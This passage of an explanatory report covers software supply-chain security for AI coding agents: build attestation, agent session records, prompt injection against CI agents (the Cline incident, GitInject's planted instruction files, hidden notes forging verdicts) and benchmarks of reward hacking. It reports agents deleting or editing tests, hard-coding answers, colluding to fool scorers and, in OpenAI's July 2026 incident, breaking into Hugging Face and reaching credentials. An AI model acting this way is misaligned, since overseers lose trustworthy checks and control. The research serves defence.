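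Rebuilding also takes time, so it could have protected Grafana from TanStack's malware only if Grafana's pipeline had waited for the result before installing. If the malicious code is in the source, both builds will contain it and match.

Kettle, an open-source tool from Confidential.ai, uses special hardware so that nobody has to repeat the build. It runs the build in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the cloud provider's software and staff can't read it. At start-up, the processor computes a digest of the software loaded into the machine. Kettle then runs the build and writes a SLSA record of the source commit, dependencies, tools and output files. It puts the digest of that record into a report that the processor signs with a key that traces back to AMD or Intel.

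A user verifies the processor's signature and compares a few digests, including the digest of the machine's starting software, which must match a published value. Earlier systems like it didn't settle how users could know that the published value was right. Arko and Asad made Kettle and its machine image reproducible, so anyone can rebuild them from public source and confirm the value.

If the design works as described, the user no longer has to trust the people who run the build service, other customers on the same hardware, or the servers that distribute the file. The user still has to trust the chip manufacturer, its firmware and the cryptography. The design is not meant to protect against an attacker who has specialist equipment and physical possession of the machine.

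Kettle also lacks a separate sandbox for the build inside the protected machine. An earlier design by Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues includes one because build scripts may attack the program that records the build. Arko and Asad list such a sandbox as a longer-term goal. The TanStack case shows why this gap matters, since the malware ran inside the build, where encryption against the cloud provider offers no protection.

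Hardware cannot prove the software's intent either. Kettle's record can prove that the build used a certain commit and certain packages, but not that they are free of backdoors. Arko and Asad write that attestation proves "provenance and build-process integrity, not software intent".

### What these records show about an agent's change

The shop's build record would look the same if a person had written the fix. It lists the commit, workflow and platform, but has no field for the author or how the author worked. A source record adds the account that made the change. That can reveal an agent with its own account, but not one whose work a developer submitted under their own name.

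Signed build records can omit information that matters. In Anthropic's internal trial, an agent opened a pull request with a GitHub token that belonged to another user. The diff might have been faultless, and a source record would have shown the other user's account. Only a log of the agent's session would have shown that the agent had searched for the token.

Many products already keep such logs. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) surveyed ten coding-agent platforms and related tools up to September 2026. Claude Code and Copilot can produce audit logs, Devin keeps a timeline of events, and GitLab records agents' sessions and can allow or block particular tools. Koch found no public system that combined such evidence into one shared set of rules for deciding when a change may proceed. The survey was a limited scan of public documents, so it could have missed private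 systems.

Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software distribution company JFrog, propose Agentic Process Evidence, a signed record that links an agent's sessions to the commit they produced. In October 2026 they wrote that no widely adopted standard for this existed. The record uses the in-toto structure and can contain the agent's model, the tools it called, the company policies it was given, the task, the person accountable for the work and anyone who reviewed it.

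A collector records the agent's prompts, replies and tool calls while it works. When somebody commits the code, the collector uploads the session logs to a registry and signs a record that contains their digests. Before a merge or release, a gate fetches the record, verifies its signature and digests, and compares its contents with the company's policy. If the record is missing, the gate blocks the change. On GitHub, the gate has to be configured to report a failure in this case, because a required check that reports "skipped" counts as satisfied.

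The format requires the name and version of the program that ran the agent, and an accountable owner. The model and the reviewers are optional in the general format, so a valid record might not show which model wrote the code or whether anybody read it. A company that wants that information has to require it in its own policy.

Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a signature cannot make a log complete or true. The record will not contain a session that never passed through the collector. The agent must also have no way to alter the logs or reach the signing key. Kainan and Hershman refer to an independent review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A record assembled from the agent's own account of its actions would therefore be poor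 evidence.

A gate can require a session record for every change from an agent's account, but this misses code that a developer copies from an agent and commits from their own account. To cover that code, the gate would have to require a declaration of whether an agent was used for every commit, including those written by hand, and would still depend on developers being honest.

Koch's own proposal, the Agile-V Assurance Spine, defines what each piece of evidence can prove. A passing unit test can't show that a person approved a change, and a review by an AI model can't count as review by an independent organisation. Approval must apply to the exact version about to be merged, and the system checks this again just before the merge. These rules would prevent the common error of approving one version and then releasing a later, altered one. Koch has published reference code as a research artifact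 and does not claim that it has proved better in production.

Two other proposals were still drafts when Kainan and Hershman described them. Agent Trace, published in January 2026 as a request for comments, records which lines of a file came from an agent. TRACE, a separate draft, records the model, the policy in force and a digest of the tool calls, but does not connect them to a commit. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) suggests instead that agents assemble software only from components that people have reviewed and certified, but this system has yet to be built.

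Kainan and Hershman do not report their system in operation either. Companies can already use build attestations, and some agent products keep session logs, but these papers document no deployment of any of the 2026 proposals for connecting the two. Regulation may not require companies to adopt one. The European Union's AI Act will require automatic logs for some high-risk AI systems from December 2027, but that requirement does not necessarily cover a coding agent that helped write another product.

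## Agents that work as steps inside the pipeline

An agent that reviews pull requests or sorts bug reports inside a pipeline job can affect releases without writing any of the code. It reads text from strangers while it has the job's permissions and sometimes access to its secrets.

### Why an agent is harder to protect than a script

Suppose the online shop has a script that adds the label "payments" to any incoming bug report that mentions a refund. A stranger can get a report mislabeled by using that word, but a properly written script won't do anything else, because it handles the report only as data.

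If an agent does the labelling, it reads the whole report and decides what to do. The model receives the shop's instructions and the stranger's report as one stream of text, and Nakibly and Babo (2026) explain in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that a model cannot reliably tell them apart. A stranger can exploit this through prompt injection, by putting instructions in the report that the agent may follow as though they came from the project's owner.

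The maintainers may never see the attack, because GitHub's web pages leave out certain comments in an issue's source text, while most agents receive that text in full. In July 2026 somebody filed a plausible crash report with the project behind Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The report contained hidden instructions for the project's duplicate-detection agent to copy the job's access token to a place where a later step might reveal it. Nakibly and Babo do not report whether the attack worked.

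Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. A review agent in a pipeline often meets all three conditions, since it holds a token, reads strangers' pull requests and posts public comments.

### Two routes from a stranger's text to the repository

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a stranger's text influencing the agent's own actions and influencing later steps through the agent's output. If the agent can run commands or edit files, the text may get it to do so on the stranger's behalf. If the model can only return text, a later step, often with permission to change the repository, may still act on what it returns.

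Google published an example workflow of the latter kind for its Gemini action. The model read a batch of new issues and returned an issue number and labels for each, and a script applied the labels. The script checked that the labels existed, but not that the issue number belonged to the batch. An issue filed by a stranger could therefore lead the model to return the number of an unrelated issue or pull request, which the script would then relabel. Wang and colleagues found more than 100 workflows that had adopted this example or a close variant. Google corrected the example after they reported the flaw.

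A GitHub template for summarising new issues had a more serious flaw. One step inserted the model's reply directly into the text of a command, so the runner could execute part of the reply. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but 93 of the workflows that Wang and colleagues flagged still used the old version, because projects that copy a template don't receive later fixes.

Removing an agent's tools therefore closes only one of the two routes. Later steps also have to treat the agent's output as untrusted, for example by accepting only labels from a fixed list and applying them only to the issue that started the job.

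### How many workflows are exposed

Wang and colleagues built a program that reads workflow files and traces a stranger's text from the issue or comment into the agent's prompt, then into the agent's output and the steps that use it. They ran it on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It flagged 519, and they confirmed 496 of these as exploitable, about 3.7% of all the workflows. Of the confirmed cases, 343 were previously unknown.

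The researchers counted a case as "confirmed" if they had reviewed the report by hand and judged that an outsider with no special permissions could exploit the workflow. They do not describe attacking any of these repositories, and they acknowledge that some paths could be hard to exploit in practice, for instance because the workflow's runs fail or a secret is missing. Of the 187 new cases they prioritised, they could formally report only 85, because the other repositories had no private channel for security reports. They received 26 replies, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24 of the cases. The replies support the researchers' judgement but cover a small part of the total.

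In 419 of the 496 cases the influence ran through the agent's output, and in 103 it acted on the agent directly (26 cases allowed both). The possible damage depended on what the workflow could do. In 391 cases it could change something on GitHub, such as a label or a comment, and in 307 it could run a command or another tool.

Wang and colleagues also examined 1,033 reusable actions listed as AI-assisted and found that only 21 offered explicit control over who may start them. Nearly a third of the actions did not use a language model, but even among the remaining 732 the share would be under 3%.

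That figure makes protection look rarer than it is, because some of the most popular actions have a built-in access control. Anthropic's Claude Code action, which has one, appeared in 5,212 workflows but only 13 of the confirmed cases, about one for every 400 workflows. GitHub's action for sending a prompt to a model, which has none, appeared in 795 workflows and 393 confirmed cases, about one for every two. The flawed GitHub template explains part of this gap, but the access control probably explains much of it. Across all the workflows with a dangerous path, 306 were safe only because of a control built into the action and 27 only because of a check the project had added, so safe defaults seem to protect far more projects than advice to maintainers does.

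### The Cline incident

A project can still turn off a safe default. The maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent with millions of users, did so on 21 December 2025, when they added an agent to sort incoming issues. The workflow used Anthropic's action with Claude Opus 4.5, let any GitHub user start it, and allowed the agent to run commands.

*Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, describes how an outsider could have exploited this. The workflow placed each issue's title directly in the agent's prompt. When the researcher tested this on a copy of the repository, a suitably worded title made the agent install and run an outsider's software in every attempt. The job had little worth stealing, since its repository token had restricted permissions and its only other secret was the key for Anthropic's model. But it shared a build cache with the workflows that published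 Cline's nightly test versions, and those workflows held tokens that could also publish Cline's ordinary releases. An attacker could have altered the cached files and waited for the nightly release to run them, much as TanStack's attacker did three months later.

The researcher reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, got no reply to several follow-up messages, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent workflows the same day, stopped using the cache in its release workflows and began replacing its credentials. On 10 February an anonymous person wrote to the researcher, claiming to have Cline publishing credentials that still worked. The researcher told Cline, which replied that it had revoked every publishing token and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases.

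At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm. Its only change was an extra installation step that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated and legitimate program. The version stayed up for about eight hours. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) rates the severity as low and says Cline's editor extensions were unaffected. After the release, Cline told the researcher that it had deleted the wrong token on 9 February and left the exposed one active. Aqua Security had a similar failure after the first Trivy breach, as did Grafana Labs after TanStack. The Hacker News reports that Cline has since moved its npm publishing to short-lived identity tokens.

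The link between the disclosure and the release is probable but unconfirmed. The disclosure showed how an issue title could be used to obtain the publishing tokens, and the release showed that somebody had obtained one. adnanthekhan presumes that the attacker used the same flaw, and found signs that someone had tampered with the nightly workflow's cache between 31 January and 3 February, but could not tell whether that person had got in through the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* entry likewise says only that the attacker "reportedly exploited" prompt injection.

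The case is relevant to the rule that keeps agents out of production because Cline's sorting agent had no publishing credentials, but according to the researcher, an outsider could still use it to reach them through the cache. Cline also required a maintainer to approve production releases, but this requirement could not stop the release in this case because anyone with the npm token could publish without going through the pipeline.

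### Instruction files from unmerged contributions

In the researcher's demonstration, the injected text was in an issue title, which the agent received as material to work on. Agents also read instruction files, where a project's owners describe its conventions, such as how to run the tests or what a review should cover. These files are useful because agents treat them as instructions from the owners.

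*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found that outsiders could write the agent's instructions. When an outsider opens a pull request, the pipeline fetches the proposed version of the project, including any instruction file the outsider added or changed. The agent loads this file before it starts the review. Although nobody has approved or merged the file, the agent gives it the same authority as one the owners wrote.

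The researchers first published the study in June 2026 and later revised it. They tested eleven attack scenarios on workflows built around agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. For each test, they created a temporary GitHub repository, installed the workflow, submitted the malicious pull request or issue and let GitHub run the job. They then checked the outcome, such as whether a token had appeared in a public comment, and deleted the repository. They ran each combination of attack and model five times. They used most workflows as the vendors had published them, but gave Google's workflow a privileged trigger so that it could receive secrets when an outsider opened a pull request. Google documents that option with a security warning.

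Isbarov and colleagues ran their attacks in real jobs and compared the results with three simulators that test agents with imitation tools. Of the 14 attacks that succeeded on GitHub, the best simulator missed 10 and the other two missed all 14. The simulators lacked details such as the token that GitHub's standard step for fetching code leaves on the runner's disk. A simulator would also have reported another attack as a serious flaw. The attack worked in all five runs when the researchers launched it from the repository owner's account, but the job never started when an outsider tried it.

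The table shows how many attacks succeeded against each model, by where the attacker put the instructions. It leaves out an attack that only runs up costs.

| Model | Text of a pull request or issue | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
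| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in the text of a pull request or issue, but seven of the nine followed both instruction files. When the researchers delivered the same instructions by both routes, in 10 of 14 comparisons the file succeeded and the pull request's description failed, so the wording of the attacks doesn't explain the difference. Instruction files also worked in every run when the researchers tried two of the attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face.

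Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both routes, so a better model can help. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed both files, and two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend. Opus 4.7 was still vulnerable to the cost attack, in which a very long pull request makes the agent write a very long answer, costing the repository's owner about $1.11 each time. This attack works without the agent doing anything forbidden, so training a model to refuse suspicious orders may not prevent it.

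Five runs per combination leave wide error margins. An attack that failed all five could still have a true success rate as high as 43%, and one that succeeded in all five could have a rate as low as 57%. An attack that works one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing all five runs, but an attacker who tries it in twenty pull requests has an 88% chance of at least one success. On GitHub, every combination gave the same result in all five runs, which makes middling success rates less likely than the margins alone suggest.

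The results will also go out of date. Isbarov and colleagues told the affected companies about the flaws before releasing their tools, so some of the attacks may no longer work. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models since then.

### What the defences stop and what they cost

Isbarov and colleagues tested defences against nine of the attacks, all delivered through pull requests. They also gave the agent five ordinary review tasks to see how much useful work it could still do under each defence.

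| Defence | Useful tasks completed | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Leave no repository token on the runner's disk | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files, including the instruction files, before the review | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Review only contributions from trusted accounts | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
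| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Those three plus trusted accounts only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

Keeping the token off the disk is the easiest measure because it takes one line of configuration and doesn't block useful work. The tool restriction, however, blocked a command that one of the five tasks needed, and removing Markdown files hides genuine documentation changes from the reviewer. For projects that accept outside contributions, the researchers recommend combining these three measures. A misleading pull-request description and the cost attack both still succeed against that combination.

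Limiting automated review to trusted accounts stopped all nine attacks, partly because the researchers chose attacks that all came from outsiders. Everyone else is refused automated review, and they may be the people an open-source project most wants it for. A company with a private repository loses much less. The filter checks the account and not the person using it, so it would not stop an attacker with a stolen developer token like those in the wfx-loot campaign. It also has no effect on an instruction file that somebody has already merged.

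Removing Markdown files may not work for long either, because vendors keep adding to the list of files that agents treat as instructions. Some agents now also load commands and tools from files in other formats, which Isbarov and colleagues did not test.

A project can instead require a maintainer to approve each run, as GitHub does by default for Copilot's workflows. Without approval the agent never starts, so all of these attacks fail, but an approved run is as exposed as before. The maintainer has to read the contribution before approving it, including any instruction files, which is some of the work the agent was supposed to save.

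### How often attackers try it

Real attempts appear to be rare. Nakibly and Babo searched for hidden text aimed at AI systems in 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, mostly from August 2025 to September 2026. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items.

In 24 cases, the text addressed a particular kind of agent that the project ran, usually the one that sorted its issues. Nine of the attacks named that agent's own tools or output fields, so the attacker must have read the workflow file first. Nineteen attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the search company Elastic. The most common aim was to steal secrets (19 attacks), and another 8 attacks tried to forge the agent's verdict.

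The true number of attempts is higher, because Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text. Their count excludes malicious instruction files and attacks written openly in an issue's title, as in the Cline demonstration. Old attacks also remain a risk, since closing an issue doesn't remove its text. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online, where any agent could read them.

Nakibly and Babo also replayed the 43 attacks against five newer models, trying each attack once per model with imitation tools. Three Claude 5.5 models and the larger of two GPT-5.6 models never complied. The smaller one, GPT-5.6 Luna, followed 8 of the 43 in full or in part. Small models are quick and cheap, so projects are likely to choose them for an agent that reads every new issue. The replay did not cover instruction files, so it doesn't show whether the newer models would resist attacks through them.

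Some of the resistance came from models not answering. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and Sonnet 5.5 to 16. That protects the secrets but leaves the issue unsorted or the code unreviewed. If the pipeline treats a missing review as no objection, a stranger could get a change through by provoking a refusal.

### When the AI reviewer is the gate

An attacker can get bad code merged without stealing a credential if they can make an AI reviewer overlook the flaw. Isbarov and colleagues tested this with a pull request that added a module to protect a website against forged requests. The module compared secret values in a way that can gradually reveal them to an attacker who measures how long each comparison takes. The pull request also included an instruction file for the reviewer, with a note that a separate team handled such problems.

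In its review, Claude said the comparison was handled appropriately and raised only minor points unrelated to security. When the researchers submitted the same code without the instruction file, Claude reported the flaw. The instruction file had the same effect on all seven models that failed the instruction-file tests, and a misleading pull-request description was enough for three of them. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) also found that misleading descriptions could sway AI reviewers when a pull request reintroduced a known vulnerability.

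Most defences that protect credentials don't help here. The agent runs no forbidden command and sends nothing to an unknown address, so restricted tools and a firewall have nothing to block. In the defence tests, neither the token measure nor the tool restriction stopped any of the four attacks of this kind. These attacks are also hard to notice afterwards, because a manipulated review looks the same as a review of sound code. Stopping the agent from merging does not restore the missing warning, and a person who sees a clean AI review may read the code less carefully.

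Attackers have tried to forge such verdicts. In July 2026, somebody filed an issue in a Microsoft repository and hid a note in it for the agent that sorts the project's issues. The note said that the issue had already passed review and told the agent to return the values that the workflow's gate checks for. When Nakibly and Babo replayed attacks against GPT-5.6 Luna, it followed four of the eight that tried to forge a verdict and four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets.

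Some projects create another opening by letting their agents leave each other notes in hidden comments. Nakibly and Babo found 47 such notes, in ten projects, that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can type the same words, so relying on these notes is safe only if the program that reads them also checks who wrote them. The researchers did not examine whether the projects do this and saw no attack that copied a project's real notes.

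They recommend that a change should never pass a security gate on a model's verdict alone. An AI reviewer can still be useful, because its objections can block a change or draw a person's attention to it. But if it raises no objections, that isn't reliable evidence that the code is safe.

The same weakness could matter even without an attacker, when a company's own coding agents write pull requests and another agent reviews them. If a coding agent updates the project's instruction file along with its code, it may change what the reviewer looks for in that pull request. Neither study tested this. A company can prevent it by having the reviewer load its instructions from the main branch, and by requiring a person to approve edits to both instruction files and workflow files.

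## Whether agents tamper with the tests that judge them

A coding agent can get a faulty change past a gate without an attacker's help. Suppose the online shop asks its agent to fix the rounding of prices and keep working until all the tests pass. If one test still fails, the agent could fix the fault in its code, but it could also delete the test or add a line that returns the expected price for the one product the test uses. The pipeline would report a pass in all three cases.

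Both shortcuts are examples of reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the task it is meant to verify. An agent that deletes the test is tampering with the check, while an agent that adds a line for one product is overfitting, because it writes code to fit the check without changing the check itself. A company can prevent tampering by locking the test files, but this doesn't prevent overfitting.

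### Why an agent may pass the check and skip the task

Developers train coding agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming task many times, a program runs tests on each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the attempts that passed. The tests stand in for what the developers want, which no program can measure directly. If the model passes by deleting a test, training reinforces deleting tests just as it reinforces good debugging.

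In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that training widens the gap between the tests and the developers' intentions, because a more capable model finds more of the places where the two differ. The team trained its model Qwen-Turbo with and without a monitor, which read the record of each attempt and lowered the reward for suspicious shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix. It then tried both versions on three variants of SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks models to fix real problems in open-source projects. The averages were:

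| Result of the attempt | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The unmonitored model passed the tests almost eight points more often than the monitored model, but its honest pass rate was about 20 points lower. Anyone who looked only at the tests would have chosen the unmonitored model. The honest pass rate somewhat favours the monitored model, because the same monitor was used to train it and to judge which attempts were honest, and the model may have learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise.

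In a technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI describes a case from its own training in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the testing setup, got hold of the original and copied it into its answer. It received a high reward, and training reinforced the behaviour.

A deployed agent gets no reward from the company's pipeline, but it may keep habits from training. A developer who tells it to get the tests passing is asking for the same result it was rewarded for in training.

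### Which parts of a gate the author can edit

In most projects, much of the gate sits in the same repository as the code, where an agent that can edit one can usually edit the other. Each part also changes for good reasons:

| Part of the gate | An ordinary reason to edit it | An edit that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The task changes what the program should do | Deleting a failing test, or making it accept a wrong answer |
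| Test settings | The tests need a newer library | Adding the failing test to the list of tests to skip |
| Thresholds, such as the share of code that tests must exercise | The team has removed a large, well-tested module | Lowering the limit to let untested code through |
| Workflow file | New code needs an extra tool on the runner | Letting the job continue after a failed scan |

At the online shop, an old test may expect the wrongly rounded price. A correct fix then has to change that test, so a blanket ban on editing tests would block the fix. A reviewer also can't treat an edited test as a sign of cheating, and has to work out whether the task required the edit.

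Tampering gets a bad change through only if the agent can edit the check, the pipeline runs the edited version, and nobody else examines the edit. The first two conditions hold by default in many projects. With GitHub's ordinary pull-request trigger, a job normally uses the pull request's versions of the tests and the workflow file.

Whether the last condition holds depends on the project's review habits. In Soualhi and Suleiman's matched samples, roughly half of the agents' combined changes merged without a visible review, so a weakened check in one of those changes would have had a fair chance of merging unnoticed.

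An agent can overfit to the tests without any of these conditions. It only has to see the tests, or learn from repeated failures what they expect. Because the diff contains no altered test, the reviewer has to notice that the new code handles too few cases.

### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

Cheating is hard to measure when a model could also have passed the tests by solving the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests contradict the written description of the task. One version changes a single expected answer, such as from the correct 4 to 5. The other keeps the original test and adds a contradictory one, so the same call has to return both 4 and 5. A program that follows the description must fail in either version, so any pass counts as cheating.

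The researchers altered tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. An AI model wrote the contradictory tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any test that either the project's original fix or the unrepaired program could pass. They gave the tasks to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. The models could read and edit the tests but were instructed to follow the description and leave the tests alone. After each failed submission, a model saw which tests had failed, and it could submit up to ten times.

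GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the tasks with contradictory tests, OpenAI's o3 cheated 49% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 50%. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the short LiveCodeBench problems with one changed answer. The models worked on these short problems in a simpler setup without tools, so task size may not explain all of the difference.

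The methods differed between companies. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which accounted for more than 79% of their cheating. GPT-5 and o3 also used three methods that left the test files alone:

- recognising a test and returning the answer it expected
- remembering earlier calls, so that the same question could get two different answers
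- changing how the program compares values, so that a wrong answer counted as equal

Each of the four methods made up more than 14% of the cheating by GPT-5 and by o3. A rule against editing tests therefore prevents only some of this cheating, even when a model obeys it.

Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts, all of which forbade changes to the tests, and found that the wording greatly affected cheating on short problems. GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92% of the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks with looser wording, but on only 1% when the prompt also included an instruction to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The same prompt lowered o3's rate from above 85% to 33%. Strict wording helped much less on the larger SWE-bench tasks, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

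Letting models end the task by asking for a person worked better on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating seems to have come from having no acceptable way to fail.

ImpossibleBench counts correcting a wrong test as cheating, even if the model explains the change openly. This is harsh, because a developer who finds a wrong test will often correct it and say so in the pull request, which most teams would welcome. But the models had clear instructions not to edit the tests, and some of the best models of 2025 broke or got around those instructions in about half of the contradictory SWE-bench tasks.

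Zhong and colleagues also tested whether other AI models could spot the cheating from session records. The models caught 86–89% of it on the short problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks, which involve several files and are closer to a company's daily work. A company that relies on an AI reviewer to notice weakened tests should expect it to miss some, even when nobody has tried to mislead it.

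### What commercial agents did when the task was possible

Agents cheat far less often when a task has an honest solution, as most tasks in a company do. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems to three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code running Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent worked in a folder where it could edit the problem, its solution file, some of the test cases and the script that ran them. The researchers withheld up to ten more test cases for each problem without telling the agents.

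They looked for reward hacking by running the hidden tests, checking for edits to the test files and asking AI models to judge the solutions. A person then reviewed everything that any of these methods had flagged. On the 145 problems with a clear description and sound tests, they found:

| Behaviour | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote expected answers into the solution | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
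| Altered the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted the test files | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Used a partial method that happened to suit many tests | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

Gabor and colleagues count only the first two rows as reward hacking. Gemini's solutions were correct and it deleted the files only after passing the tests, so they think it had learned to clean up its own test files. Deleting tests would still be a problem in a company's repository, where they also catch later changes that break the code.

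The partial methods are harder to classify. A typical one solved the small cases properly and returned a fixed answer for the large ones. This might be an honest best effort, and Gabor and colleagues describe it as misaligned without calling it reward hacking. Either way, the shop gets code that passes its tests but doesn't work in general. In three cases, Claude Code's partial method also passed the hidden tests.

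The other nine problems had faulty tests. Some accepted only one of several correct answers, and some contradicted the description. Codex wrote in the expected answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the jump from about 1% to between 22% and 44% shows that agents cheat much more often when the test is wrong, which is consistent with ImpossibleBench.

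These commercial agents ran models from 2025. The researchers also tested ten models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a common setup. Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less with each generation, but there was no significant trend across all the models. Gabor and colleagues caution that the benchmark's problems stayed the same while the models improved, so newer models may instead cheat on harder tasks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

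### Overfitting in large programs

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents the harder task of building complete programs. The 30 programs ranged from a small parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agents worked with visible tests that tried each feature separately. The researchers then ran hidden tests that added no new requirements but combined the same features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, and a hidden test would do both at once.

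Their measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all the agents came close to passing every visible test, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the gap between visible and hidden test scores averaged 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts.

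The gap also grew with program size. The cutoff for the worst tenth of runs rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference version's length. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those above 25,000. A 100-point gap means the program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. However, length explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

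The most blatant case involved a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program that managed the attempts kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. A company that lets an agent retry until the pipeline passes makes the same kind of selection.

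Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often an agent wrote a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Lack of skill could explain some of the gap, so Zhao and colleagues overstate their case when they call all of it reward hacking. The hidden tests are harder, so an unfinished program would do worse on them even if the agent had not gamed the tests. Weaker models also had larger gaps, which fits lack of skill at least as well as gaming. Whatever its cause, the gap measures how far passing tests can overstate a program's quality, which a company needs to know if it relies on tests alone.

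Writing more tests did not reliably close the gap. When the researchers let agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but grew by 25 points for the compiler. It hardly changed on several other tasks.

In the Qwen Team's records, an automated review of Qwen-Turbo's training attempts found that the model overfitted to visible tests in 30% of them, tampered with tests in 3.69%, and tampered with the surrounding test machinery in 8.25%. One attempt can fall into several categories, so these percentages can't be added together.

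In these runs, about 60% of all attempts passed, compared with 47% of those in which the model tampered with tests and 41% of those in which it tampered with the machinery. The Qwen Team credits its earlier work on closing loopholes for the lower pass rates. Another possible reason is that a model is more likely to tamper when it is already failing. The rates come from one model in training, where it tries many approaches and a pass is the only aim, so they are weak evidence of how often a finished product tampers.

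### The July 2026 case at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation shared messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer or tamper with it, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and reached credentials for a continuous integration platform there. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (2026), five agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code that day.

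The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In either case, the agents gained nothing from the attack. Most already had the answer but believed the scorer would also check how they had got it, which OpenAI's version of the scorer did not do.

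Impossible tasks were again a large part of the cause. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board.

### Whether company pipelines should expect the same

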